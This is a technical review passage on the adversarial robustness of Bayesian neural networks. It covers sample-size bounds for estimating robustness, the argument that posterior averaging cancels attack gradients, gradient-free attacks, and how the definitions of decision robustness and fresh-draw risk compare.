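Each draw gives a yes or a no, so estimating p₁ or p₂ is like estimating the bias of a coin. Write p for whichever probability is wanted, θ for the error one will tolerate, and γ for the probability of exceeding it. The goal is an estimate p̂ with

P( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ γ

Cardelli and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior, and for the label variant also a label for x.
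2. Run a verifier on the resulting deterministic network and record 1 if T contains a bad input, 0 if it does not.
3. Update the share of ones, p̂, and a confidence interval [a, b] for p that misses the true value with probability at most α, where α is smaller than γ.
4. Compute how many draws the guarantee requires, taking the smaller of the Chernoff and Massart sample sizes.
5. Stop if that number has been reached. Otherwise draw again.

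The Chernoff sample size does not depend on p. For n independent draws, the probability of an error larger than θ is at most 2·exp(−2nθ²), and setting this no higher than γ gives

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 200 × ln 40 ≈ 737.8, so 738 draws are enough for any BNN and any input. The size of the network affects only how much computation each verification takes.

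Fewer draws are enough if p is close to 0 or 1, because almost every draw then gives the same answer. Massart's bound makes use of this but requires p, the very number one is trying to estimate. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, replace p with the end of the confidence interval nearest to one half, which is the most pessimistic value in it. If b is below one half, the requirement is

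n > (2 / 9θ²) · ln( 2/(γ − α) ) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ)

The formula uses γ − α because the interval may miss p, and that risk counts toward the allowed failure probability γ. For small θ, the product of the last two factors is close to 9b(1 − b), which is nine times the variance of a single yes-or-no draw with probability b. That variance is 0.09 at b = 0.1, compared with 0.25 at b = 0.5. With b = 0.1, θ = γ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 88.9 × 3.91 × 0.9275 ≈ 322.5, so 323 draws are enough instead of 738. If every network passes and the interval is the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, a direct calculation shows that the algorithm stops after 152 draws.

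For p near 1, the published formula has a wrong sign. Estimating p is the same task as estimating 1 − p, so when the lower end a is above one half, the factors should be (3(1 − a) + θ)(3a − θ). Cardelli and colleagues print 3a + θ instead, as do Jegourel and colleagues in the 2018 paper. The proof in the appendix of Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, has the minus sign, so the plus sign is a mistake in the statement of the theorem. The mistake is safe because it only adds draws.

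| Error θ and failure probability γ | α | Chernoff | Massart, b = 0.1 | Massart, a = 0.9, as printed | Massart, a = 0.9, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.01 | 738 | 323 | 335 | 323 |
| 0.075 and 0.075 | 0.05 | 292 | 171 | 181 | 171 |

The lower row gives the settings that Cardelli and colleagues used in all their experiments, and they report the figures 292, 171 and 181 themselves. They assigned two thirds of the allowed error probability to the confidence interval (α = 0.05 out of 0.075). Jegourel and colleagues found that an α much closer to zero reduces the number of draws further. When p lies roughly between 0.23 and 0.79, the Massart formula requires more draws than the Chernoff bound, so the algorithm uses the Chernoff figure of 292.

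### What the guarantee covers

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unsound in general to check a confidence interval after every draw and stop once it is narrow enough. The estimate and the interval's width are correlated, so stopping this way can invalidate the statistical guarantee. Budde and colleagues count the Massart scheme as sound, but describe it as a two-step method that first uses part of the allowed error probability to compute a rough interval and then calculates the remaining sample size. The algorithm that Cardelli and colleagues adopted instead recomputes the interval after every draw.

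This is probably harmless in practice. Jegourel and colleagues ran the scheme with Clopper–Pearson intervals 200 times for each of seven true probabilities, and at least 99% of the estimates fell within the tolerated error, above the intended 95%. Someone who needs a strict guarantee can fix the number of draws in advance, which Budde and colleagues recommend doing with Clopper–Pearson intervals. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, these require at most 9,701 draws, compared with 18,445 for the Chernoff formula, and the reduction does not depend on p being near 0 or 1.

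The bounds also assume independent draws. Variational inference and dropout provide these, but successive HMC samples are correlated because they come from one chain. Drawing at random, with replacement, from a stored list of HMC samples restores independence, but the estimate then applies only to that list and misses any part of the posterior that the chain did not explore.

The verification step can introduce a larger error. Cardelli and colleagues describe two ways to carry it out. One is a reachability method developed by Wenjie Ruan and colleagues, which bounds all the outputs a network can produce on T and returns the inputs that produce the extremes. The other is to attack each sampled model separately with FGSM or PGD. If the attack misses a bad input, the algorithm records a 0 instead of a 1, which makes the estimate of p too low and the estimated robustness too high.

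More draws do not correct this error. Suppose half of the sampled models have a bad input and the attack finds it in 80% of those cases. The estimate of p then converges to 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the reported robustness to 0.6. After 738 draws one can be 95% confident that the reported figure is within 0.05 of 0.6, but the true robustness is 0.5. The guarantee therefore applies to the share of networks that withstand this particular attack. Cardelli and colleagues describe this configuration as a test against known attacks, but their violin plots and their comparisons of posteriors on misclassification all use it.

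### The MNIST and traffic-sign experiments

Only the smallest experiment used the reachability method. Cardelli and colleagues trained a fully connected BNN with 512 hidden units to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, and examined two randomly selected images under the softmax variant. The method could not handle perturbations of the whole image, so T allowed changes only to one small marked feature of each digit, within a box of edge length ε. They varied ε and δ and estimated robustness for posteriors from HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout.

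Robustness necessarily fell as ε grew or δ shrank. The three posteriors had similar accuracies but differed in how their robustness fell. With HMC it declined gradually over a wide range of settings, with variational inference it declined smoothly but varied less, and with dropout it dropped sharply from 1 to 0. An ordinary network would also show a sharp drop, because at any given ε and δ a single network either has a bad input or does not. Networks sampled with dropout that all fail at the same ε can hardly differ much in the behaviour being tested. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that, under attack, dropout underestimates model uncertainty and the Gaussian assumption of variational inference may also be inadequate.

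The larger experiments used the label variant and gradient attacks on each sampled network. For MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues trained the fully connected network on all ten digits and estimated the robustness of 50 random test images at several attack strengths. The estimates gathered near 0 and 1 for variational inference, and especially for dropout, but clustered around their mean for HMC. HMC was more robust than dropout under strong attacks, and dropout compared well only under weak ones. Verifying one image took 120 seconds on average.

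Averages alone would hide part of this pattern, because a posterior that scores 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest has the same mean robustness as one that scores 0.5 on every image. The models sampled from the first posterior succeed and fail together, while those from the second have weaknesses on different images or at different attack strengths. Middling scores are harder to interpret in the label variant, because a network with uncertain predictions also produces them through the random label. The HMC network was only about 87% accurate on MNIST, so some of its middling scores may reflect uncertain predictions rather than varied weights.

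The experiment does not test whether posterior uncertainty could flag adversarial inputs, although Cardelli and colleagues took the HMC values as a sign that it could. Each sampled network was tested on an input optimised against it alone, whereas a detector would compare the networks' predictions for the same submitted image. Robustness can be 0.5 even when the networks agree almost completely on every image in T, as the example of a hundred networks shows.

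For the traffic signs, Cardelli and colleagues used two classes from GTSRB, a German collection of photographs, and a convolutional network with 25 filters of 3 × 3 pixels followed by a layer of 256 units. The network had about 4.3 million weights and an accuracy of around 92%. They give no separate count of images for this test. The networks were much less robust than those for MNIST, as they had expected of convolutional networks. HMC kept some robustness and had the best scores in all the tests, though it was sometimes less accurate than dropout or variational inference. Repeating the experiments with FGSM instead of PGD gave the same qualitative results, with slight numerical differences that they attribute to FGSM being the weaker attack.

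Cardelli and colleagues conclude from these results that probabilistic robustness is useful for choosing between models. On MNIST, someone who cares only about ordinary accuracy would pick dropout, while someone making risk-sensitive decisions might accept HMC's lower accuracy for its greater robustness. The comparison is uneven, however, because they chose the dropout rate by searching for the highest test accuracy, which may account for part of dropout's lead. They also report no convergence check for HMC on 4.3 million weights, far above the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues later gave as its practical limit. The ranking therefore applies to these particular approximations and is weak evidence about Bayesian inference itself.

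The tolerated error limits how finely one can compare results for individual images. Each estimate may be off by 0.075 in either direction, so estimates for two posteriors with the same true robustness can differ by 0.15 while both stay within this margin. Each estimate also has a probability of up to 7.5% of falling outside the margin, which allows for an average of almost four such errors among 50 images. A sharp transition from 1 to 0 is far too large to be sampling error, but a small difference between two posteriors on one image could be.

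This precision is too coarse to measure rare failures. If no sampled network fails, the true share of vulnerable networks could still be several percent. Jegourel and colleagues needed about 790,000 draws to estimate a probability of one in a thousand to within a tenth of its value. The algorithm of Cardelli and colleagues takes 120 seconds per image and uses at most 292 draws, so each draw takes at least 0.4 seconds on average. At that speed, 790,000 draws would take about 90 hours for a single image. Certified bounds have no sampling error. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) computes them by searching the space of weights for regions where every network is safe.

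## The argument that averaging cancels the attacker's gradient, 2020 to 2022

Cardelli and colleagues tested each sampled model separately, against its own worst-case input. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on that study, instead considered an attacker who follows the average gradient of all the sampled models, as Zimmermann had done against Adv-BNN. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, they argued that in a certain limit this average is zero at almost every data point, even where the gradients of the individual networks are not. FGSM and PGD would then have no direction to follow. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the same six researchers (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) described the cancellation as a conjecture and proved a narrower version of it.

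### The theorem and its proof

The claim is that for almost every x on the data manifold

E_w[ ∇ₓ L(f_w(x), y) ] = 0

The left-hand side is the gradient of the average loss, so the theorem concerns the average-loss attack started from an unaltered input. The 2020 version assumes infinitely wide networks, unlimited training data, and training to full convergence, so that every sampled model has zero loss on the whole manifold. It also assumes that the manifold is smooth almost everywhere, that the prior is uninformative (uniform or very wide), and that the models are sampled from the true posterior.

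The proof splits the gradient into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, the part along it is zero for every network. If the data filled the whole input space, there would be no perpendicular part, and gradient attacks would fail against ordinary networks too. On this account, adversarial examples can exist only because the set of real images has fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.

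To deal with the perpendicular part of the gradient, Carbone and colleagues take any fully trained network and add a function that is zero on the manifold but reverses that part at x. If width is unlimited, some set of weights produces the resulting network. The two networks fit the data equally well and, under an uninformative prior, get the same posterior weight, so their perpendicular gradients cancel in the average.

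The last step has a gap. Every network may have a mirror image while the mirror images as a group occupy a smaller region of weight space, and then the average is not zero. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups need equal probability. They obtain it from a known result: as its width grows, a BNN with independent Gaussian priors converges to a Gaussian process. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process at x is a weighted sum of terms K(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ, where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. If K depends on the dot product, K = g(x·xᵢ), then its slope in a direction v is

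g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

If the data lie on a linear subspace and v is perpendicular to it, v·xᵢ is zero for every training input, so every term in the sum is zero. The kernels of wide fully connected networks also depend on x·x, whose slope along v is zero for the same reason. This part of the argument holds for any amount of data. The gradient along the subspace still vanishes only if the loss is zero.

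The result assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace, which is a much stronger assumption than a smooth surface and does not hold for images of digits. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradient to cancel approximately on curved surfaces, though they do not prove it. They reason that with many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances.

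Suppose that a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to it are always multiplied by zero during training, so their posterior is the same as their prior, which is symmetric around zero. Changing the sign of all these weights gives an equally probable network that responds to a pixel value of x as the original does to −x. The averaged prediction is therefore a symmetric function of the pixel's value, with slope zero at black. This version of the argument doesn't require infinite width or infinite data. It extends to training data in any linear subspace if the network is fully connected and its first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal variance.

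The cancellation does not require Bayesian inference. Plain gradient descent without weight decay leaves the corner pixel's weights at their random starting values, so a single network responds to that pixel arbitrarily, but these responses would also cancel in an average over many networks with different random starts. Carbone and colleagues themselves think the posterior is unlikely to be the only ensemble with this property.

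There is also a difficulty with the claim about individual networks. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if a sampled model has exactly zero loss at x, its loss is at a minimum there and its gradient is zero in every direction. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) ∇ₓm

where p is the probability of the correct class and m is its lead over the other class in raw score. The factor 1 − p is zero when the loss is zero. In the exact limit, then, the loss gradients vanish one network at a time and there is nothing left to cancel. What can remain different from zero, and does cancel, is the slope of the raw scores. Cancellation of loss gradients matters only when the loss is small but positive, as it is in practice.

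### Two networks with opposite slopes

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and all real data have x₂ = 0. Two equally probable networks give the correct class these leads in raw score:

Network A: m = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 10x₂²
Network B: m = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 10x₂²

The networks behave identically on real data. The attacker starts from the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and may change only x₂, by at most 0.5 in either direction.

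| x₂ | Probability of the correct class, A / B | Average probability | Slope of the loss in x₂, A / B | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.36 / 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.87 | −0.10 / 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.84 / 7.59 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 / 0.12 | 0.43 | 1.88 / 11.45 | 6.7 |

The two slopes cancel at the data point, so an attack that starts there and follows the average slope does not move. The posterior decision is still wrong at x₂ = 0.5 and, by symmetry, at x₂ = −0.5. If the attacker first moves x₂ to 0.1, even by a random step, the average slope is clearly upward, and following it easily leads to the adversarial example.

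A zero average gradient at x does not rule out an adversarial input at a finite distance. For example, a function symmetric about x can have zero gradient there and still decrease on both sides. To rule out such an input, the prediction would have to stay nearly constant over the whole allowed set, but the theorem covers only points on the data manifold.

The theorem's guarantee is even weaker for a sampled model. Network A fails at −0.5 and Network B at 0.5, so P_safe is zero and the fresh-draw risk is one half. Bortolussi and colleagues state that the variance of the perpendicular gradient does not vanish in general and that the robustness appears only in expectation.

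An attack can follow the gradient of the networks' average loss or the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. At a data point where the networks agree on the probabilities, both attacks start in the same direction, so the cancellation stops both. Away from such a point the directions can differ, and experiments that follow the average of the individual gradients do not measure the strongest attack on the posterior decision.

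### How gradients shrank in the experiments

The most direct test used a known data manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues placed all inputs on the line x₁ = x₂ in a plane and trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a quadratic function of x₁. For networks trained with HMC and an assumed observation noise of 0.1, the slope perpendicular to the line, averaged over 70 points, fell from 0.113 with 16 hidden units to 0.048 with 512. For ordinary networks, it fell from 0.434 to 0.123. The slope along the line stayed near 1.3 for these HMC networks and 1.5 for the ordinary networks as width increased.

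The HMC slopes were clearly smaller, but width also reduced the slope of ordinary networks by more than two thirds, so part of the effect is not due to averaging. Bortolussi and colleagues write that the average fell with width at every noise level, but in their table, at a noise of 0.4, it rises from 0.056 at 16 units to 0.061 at 64 before dropping to 0.013.

The HMC figures probably do not measure an approach to infinite width. Swapping the two input weights of every hidden unit reflects the network's function across the line x₁ = x₂. If both weights have the same prior, the exact posterior assigns the same density to the original and reflected networks, so at points on the line the average slope across it should be zero with 16 units as well as with 512. If so, the remaining slopes come from the limited HMC sample.

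Carbone and colleagues varied both network width and the amount of training data on "half moons", a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained networks with HMC, using 32 to 512 units per layer and 5,000 to 15,000 training points, and kept those with more than 80% accuracy. They then computed the average gradient from 250 draws at 100 test points. The average gradient shrank as width and training data increased.

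For images they used an HMC network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about 1.8 million weights, and a variational network. They describe the variational network's architecture inconsistently, as three hidden layers of 512 units in the text and as convolutional in the appendix. Test accuracy on MNIST was about 95% for both networks, and on FashionMNIST it was 89% for HMC and 92% for variational inference. They computed every pixel's average gradient on 1,000 test images. The values shrank as they averaged more draws and settled near zero at around 100 draws, faster for HMC than for variational inference.

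This last result is weaker support than it looks, because averaging reduces random variation whatever the true mean is. If a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across networks, a single draw typically has a size near 1 and an average of 100 draws has a size near 0.14. The plot therefore shows a steep fall even though the average converges to 0.1 rather than zero. A small remaining gradient can also be enough for an attack. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, and Carbone and colleagues note that tiny gradients with a meaningful sign could still produce effective attacks.

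They therefore compared FGSM and PGD with a gradient-free attack that moves every pixel by +ε or −ε at random. They used 500 images per dataset, ε = 0.1, 250 posterior draws and 15 PGD steps. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and posterior | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
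| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues correctly took this as evidence that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective, but it is also evidence against reading the PGD column as a measure of robustness. The random attack stays within the same allowed set, so the true robust accuracy of the HMC model on MNIST is at most 85%, whatever the accuracy under PGD. A proper search within the set should lower accuracy further than random signs do, but the table doesn't show by how much.

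The 2022 experiments did not include the comparison with random signs. They used networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, 50 draws per gradient, and a third attack, by Carlini and Wagner. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD failed on 86.4% of images for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. On FashionMNIST at ε = 0.05, the figures were 63.9%, 58.1% and 41.0%. This order matches the theory, since HMC should come closest to the true posterior. However, the HMC network was also the least accurate on unaltered images (91.4% on MNIST, against 98.4% for the ordinary network). Feng and colleagues later re-evaluated models of this kind and obtained much lower robust accuracy.

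Both studies also compared more than a thousand network configurations. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones changed their predictions less under FGSM, but among accurate ordinary networks, higher accuracy went with larger changes. Variational networks behaved more like the ordinary ones. The attack strength differed between the three methods, so the plots can be used to compare trends but not levels of robustness. The plots also depend on FGSM, which would fail if the gradients were uninformative.

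### Gradients that vanish before averaging

If averaging causes the cancellation, single networks should have sizeable gradients and only the average should be small. Carbone and colleagues illustrated this with a few example images. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) checked it on 10,000 test images in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. They used the code and settings from Carbone and colleagues' HMC and variational models on MNIST. They counted a gradient as vanished if its Euclidean length was below 10⁻⁸, both for each of 15 models and for the 15 combined. These are the percentages of vanished gradients for a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

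| Training method | Vanished, single models | Vanished, 15 models combined |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Variational inference | 60.6 | 82.0 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient sampling | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary training | 77.6 | 79.9 |

The third row is an approximate sampler that adds noise to ordinary training and periodically restarts it with a high learning rate. For a larger network, 84.7% of the single variational gradients had vanished. Gubri and colleagues report a range of 60.6% to 86.6% for HMC and variational models, though the highest value for those models in their table is 85.6%.

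The likely cause is saturation. When a network is almost certain of the right class, the formula for ∇ₓL gives a loss gradient close to zero, however steep the network's raw scores are. If ∇ₓm has length 1, a lead of about 18.4 reduces the loss gradient to 10⁻⁸. The ordinary network saturates nearly as often as the HMC model, so overconfidence on an easy dataset explains the pattern better than any Bayesian effect. Only 2.8% of the single variational gradients had vanished on CIFAR-10, and only 0.15% on ImageNet.

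A saturated network can still be easy to fool. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss at x is too small to use numerically, but an attacker can replace that loss with a difference of raw scores, whose gradient does not include the factor 1 − p.

The HMC row is strong evidence that cancellation did not cause most of the vanishing gradients in that model. Cancellation could still have occurred on the remaining images, because a threshold of 10⁻⁸ detects it poorly. Averaging 15 independent gradients with mean zero shortens them by a factor of about four, far too little to push an ordinary-sized gradient below the threshold. The increase from 60.6% to 82.0% for variational inference could come from cancellation or from saturation of the combined output. Saturation may not explain every result, because in the 2022 experiments the Carlini–Wagner attack, which in its usual form works on raw scores,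 did hardly better than PGD against the HMC network on MNIST (85.9% against 86.4%).

### Attacks that do not use the gradient

Carbone and colleagues listed the weak points of their result openly. Nobody ever reaches the limit in practice, there was no rigorous way to tell how close a given BNN is to it, accurate inference is very hard for large networks, and they had tested only two attacks, both based on gradients. Two of the six then addressed the last point with a new co-author. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, attacked the averaged prediction in three ways:

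- **Zeroth-order optimisation** queries the BNN at slightly different inputs, estimates the gradient from the changes in loss, and passes the estimate to PGD or FGSM.
- **A surrogate model** is an ordinary network trained to imitate the BNN's predictions. The attacker runs PGD on the surrogate and submits the result to the BNN.
- **A genetic algorithm** starts from random perturbations within the allowed set, keeps those with the higher loss in randomly drawn pairs, combines and mutates them, and repeats.

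They compared these attacks with PGD on 500 test images per dataset, using five approximate inference methods. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, HMC networks kept a robust accuracy of about 95% under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD, the surrogate attack fell between them, and zeroth-order optimisation only matched PGD. On FashionMNIST at ε = 0.05, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC, but PGD was the strongest attack for the other inference methods.

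Many images on which PGD had failed therefore did have adversarial examples well within the allowed set, as in the two-network sketch. The size of the genetic algorithm's advantage over PGD is less certain, because PGD ran for only five steps with one restart and might have found some of the same examples with a longer search. Yuan and colleagues still considered the HMC networks much more robust than ordinary ones. However, a genetic algorithm searches 784 dimensions inefficiently, so its failures are weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

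Bortolussi and colleagues also report that BNNs resist gradient-free attacks, but they tested only zeroth-order optimisation. That method estimates the gradient that is supposed to vanish, so it tends to fail for the same reasons as PGD. It was also the only gradient-free attack that had shown no advantage over PGD on HMC networks. Their result therefore adds little independent support. In their limitations, they claim a guarantee only against gradient-based attacks and leave open whether the protection extends further.

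The journal version of the theorem keeps the same assumptions of infinite width, a linear subspace and the true posterior, but one sentence of the abstract is more cautious. The 2022 abstract states that the average gradient vanishes even when each sampled network "is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks". In the 2025 version of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) write only that the sampled networks do not have vanishing gradients, although the introduction keeps the older wording. The newer wording is closer to the proof, which constructs networks with opposite slopes at a data point but does not show that any of them misclassifies a nearby input.

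## Decision robustness and how the definitions differ, 2021 to 2023

The cancellation argument concerned the average over the posterior, while the measures of Cardelli and colleagues test sampled models one at a time. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) developed a method for proving guarantees about the average, because people who use BNNs normally average the predictions of many networks and need that averaged prediction to stay correct.

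For a true class c, they require that

E_w[ softmax_c(f_w(x̃)) ] ≥ E_w[ softmax_j(f_w(x̃)) ]

for every other class j and every x̃ in the allowed set. (Their printed formula has c and j swapped, which would make the true class the least probable one.)

Berrada and colleagues stress that the average must be over the softmax outputs, not the raw scores. The choice can change the decision. Suppose there are two classes and three equally probable networks, and the true class's raw score minus the other's is −1.2, −1.2 and 10. The mean difference is 2.5, so averaging the raw scores gives the right answer. The true class's probabilities are 0.23, 0.23 and almost 1, with a mean of 0.49, so the posterior decision is wrong. Averaging raw scores is the geometric-mean rule from the appendix to *Adv-BNN*.

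### Safe outputs and the two formal definitions

Wicker and colleagues had bounded only P_safe in a conference paper of 2020. Their 2023 paper added decision robustness and defined both properties with the same two sets. T is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. S is a set of safe outputs, described by linear inequalities. To require the correct class c, S contains every list of outputs in which c comes first:

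S = { p : p_c − p_j ≥ 0 for every other class j }

Probabilistic robustness is then

P_safe(T, S) = P_w( f_w(x̃) ∈ S for every x̃ ∈ T )

and the BNN has decision robustness if

ŷ(x̃) ∈ S for every x̃ ∈ T

Read literally, the last line compares a class label with a set of output lists. For classification, Wicker and colleagues in effect check the averaged probabilities, so the condition becomes E_w[ softmax(f_w(x̃)) ] ∈ S for every x̃ in T. They describe Berrada and colleagues' specification as a subset of this definition. The definition also covers regression, where the decision is the mean output.

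Wicker and colleagues keep both properties because each describes something different. P_safe is the share of the posterior that meets the specification, which they regard as a general measure of a BNN's compliance. Decision robustness concerns the BNN's final answer. It either holds or fails, whereas P_safe is a number, so someone has to choose a threshold for it. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they called a region of inputs safe if P_safe was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05. For two industrial regression tasks, they used 0.7 for both thresholds.

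Unlike P_safe, decision robustness also depends on the loss. In the opening example, a missed warning sign incurs three times the loss of a false alarm, so the system should answer "speed limit" only when the averaged probability of that class is above 0.75. If all of a BNN's networks output 0.60 for "speed limit" throughout T, its P_safe is 1 for the set S above, but its decision is "warning". To make the two properties comparable under this loss, S would have to require a probability of at least 0.75.

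S can also describe uncertainty instead of a correct class. Wicker and colleagues tested whether a BNN stays uncertain on images that belong to none of its classes. For a two-class traffic-sign network, S contained the outputs in which neither class had a probability above 0.55. If two equally probable networks are certain of opposite classes, their averaged output gives each class 0.50 and lies in S, but P_safe is zero because neither network is uncertain. The averaged version is clearly the useful one here, because disagreement between networks is one way a BNN expresses uncertainty.

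Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, kept only the decision. They wrote that the notion in the 2020 conference paper is "not directly related to adversarial attacks on the BNN decision", although two of them had co-written it. Their own definition compares the decision at x̃ with the decision at the original input x:

‖ŷ(x̃) − ŷ(x)‖ ≤ γ for every x̃ ∈ T

This suits regression, where γ is a tolerated change in the output. The distance between class labels such as 3 and 7 has no meaning, so in classification γ has to be small enough that any change of label exceeds it. Like the measures of Cardelli and colleagues, the definition ignores the true label.

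### One fresh draw per query

Neither property describes a system that draws a new network for each query, but research on randomized classifiers provides a measure for that case. In that research, the randomness may come from noise in the input, a random choice between a few networks, or any distribution over weights, including a posterior.

An early definition, in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), compares distributions of labels. A classifier is robust if, on all but a small share of inputs, no allowed perturbation moves its label distribution by more than ε. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) develops this approach with several ways of measuring the change. If the measure is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, then a single draw's chance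 of error at x̃ exceeds its chance at x by at most ε. But the definition itself does not involve the correct label.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, counted errors directly. They described attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks one classifier at random from a finite set and the attacker maximises the expected error. They contrasted this mixture, in which each classifier's influence equals its probability of being picked, with majority voting, in which minority votes have no effect on the output.

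For a BNN, the corresponding quantity at one test input is the fresh-draw risk:

ρ = max over x̃ ∈ T of P_w( f_w is wrong at x̃ )

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines adversarial risk as the average of this quantity over the data. The attacker knows the classifier completely and can query it without limit, but cannot know or influence the random draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also requires the draw to be independent of the input. The risk applies to a single answer. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error, a risk of 0.1 per query becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 after ten queries.

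Measurements of robustness under this definition have gone wrong too. Pinot and colleagues trained a mixture for CIFAR-10 that used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network with probability 0.2. They reported an accuracy of 0.55 under an attack on the mixture, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone.

If the main network in the mixture was as vulnerable as that baseline, these figures cannot both come from the strongest attack. An attacker who ignores the second network can fool the main one on at least 58% of images. The mixture is right at most 20% of the time on those images, so its accuracy is at most 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that the second network had no robustness of its own. Attacking it on the remaining 42% of images lowers the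 limit to 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45. They also report that two groups later broke this defence independently.

They also worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one alone, and let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but no single perturbation fools both. Randomizing beats the better classifier if and only if

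q > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case the best choice is always 50/50, with a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. With η₁ = 0.4, η₂ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the risk is 0.35, which is lower than 0.4. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect q to be small in practice, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another.

### Three games between attacker and BNN

The definitions differ in what the attacker knows when choosing the input and in whether the system uses one network or the average. Each can be written as a game for a single test image, where a tie between classes counts as an error.

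| Game | Order of play | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Draw seen | The system draws a network, the attacker sees it and then chooses x̃ | 1 − P_safe |
| Draw unseen | The attacker chooses x̃, then the system draws a network | ρ, the fresh-draw risk |
| Average | The attacker chooses x̃, and the system outputs the posterior decision | 0 if the BNN has decision robustness, otherwise 1 |

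As the road-sign example suggested, the attacker never does better by choosing before the draw than after it. To prove this, fix any input x̃ in T. Every network that is wrong at x̃ is also wrong somewhere in T, so

P_w( f_w is wrong at x̃ ) ≤ P_w( f_w is wrong somewhere in T ) = 1 − P_safe

The right-hand side does not depend on x̃, so the inequality also holds for the input that maximizes the left-hand side, which gives ρ ≤ 1 − P_safe.

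Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the same inequality averaged over the data, and they give the difference a name, the matching penny gap. In the game of matching pennies, a player who knows the opponent's choice always wins, and one who has to guess wins half the time. The gap at one test image is

(share of networks that some x̃ in T fools) − (largest share that a single x̃ fools)

which equals (1 − P_safe) − ρ. In one of their examples, two linear classifiers each have an adversarial risk of 1/3, and no linear classifier does better. A 50/50 random choice between them has a risk of 1/4. The difference of 1/12 comes from a data point with probability 1/6 at which each classifier can be fooled, but only by different perturbations, so the gap there is 1/2.

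The number of perturbations the attacker needs limits the gap. If k perturbations together fool every vulnerable network, at least one of them fools a share of at least (1 − P_safe)/k. When a single perturbation fools every vulnerable network, the attacker gains nothing from seeing which network was drawn.

Measuring ρ requires its own attack objective. The share of wrong networks changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker has to maximise something smoother. Maximising the average loss, the obvious substitute, can give the wrong answer. In the earlier comparison of inputs A and B, an attacker maximising average loss would choose A, where one network in three is wrong, and would report a fresh-draw risk of 1/3. The true value is 1, because all three networks are wrong at B.

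A low average loss is still useful to a defender. A network that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If someone can prove what the largest average loss in T is, dividing it by 0.69 gives an upper bound on ρ.

### Two examples in which the games disagree

No such ordering exists for the averaged decision. The two examples below are invented, and their figures come from simple arithmetic, not from experiments.

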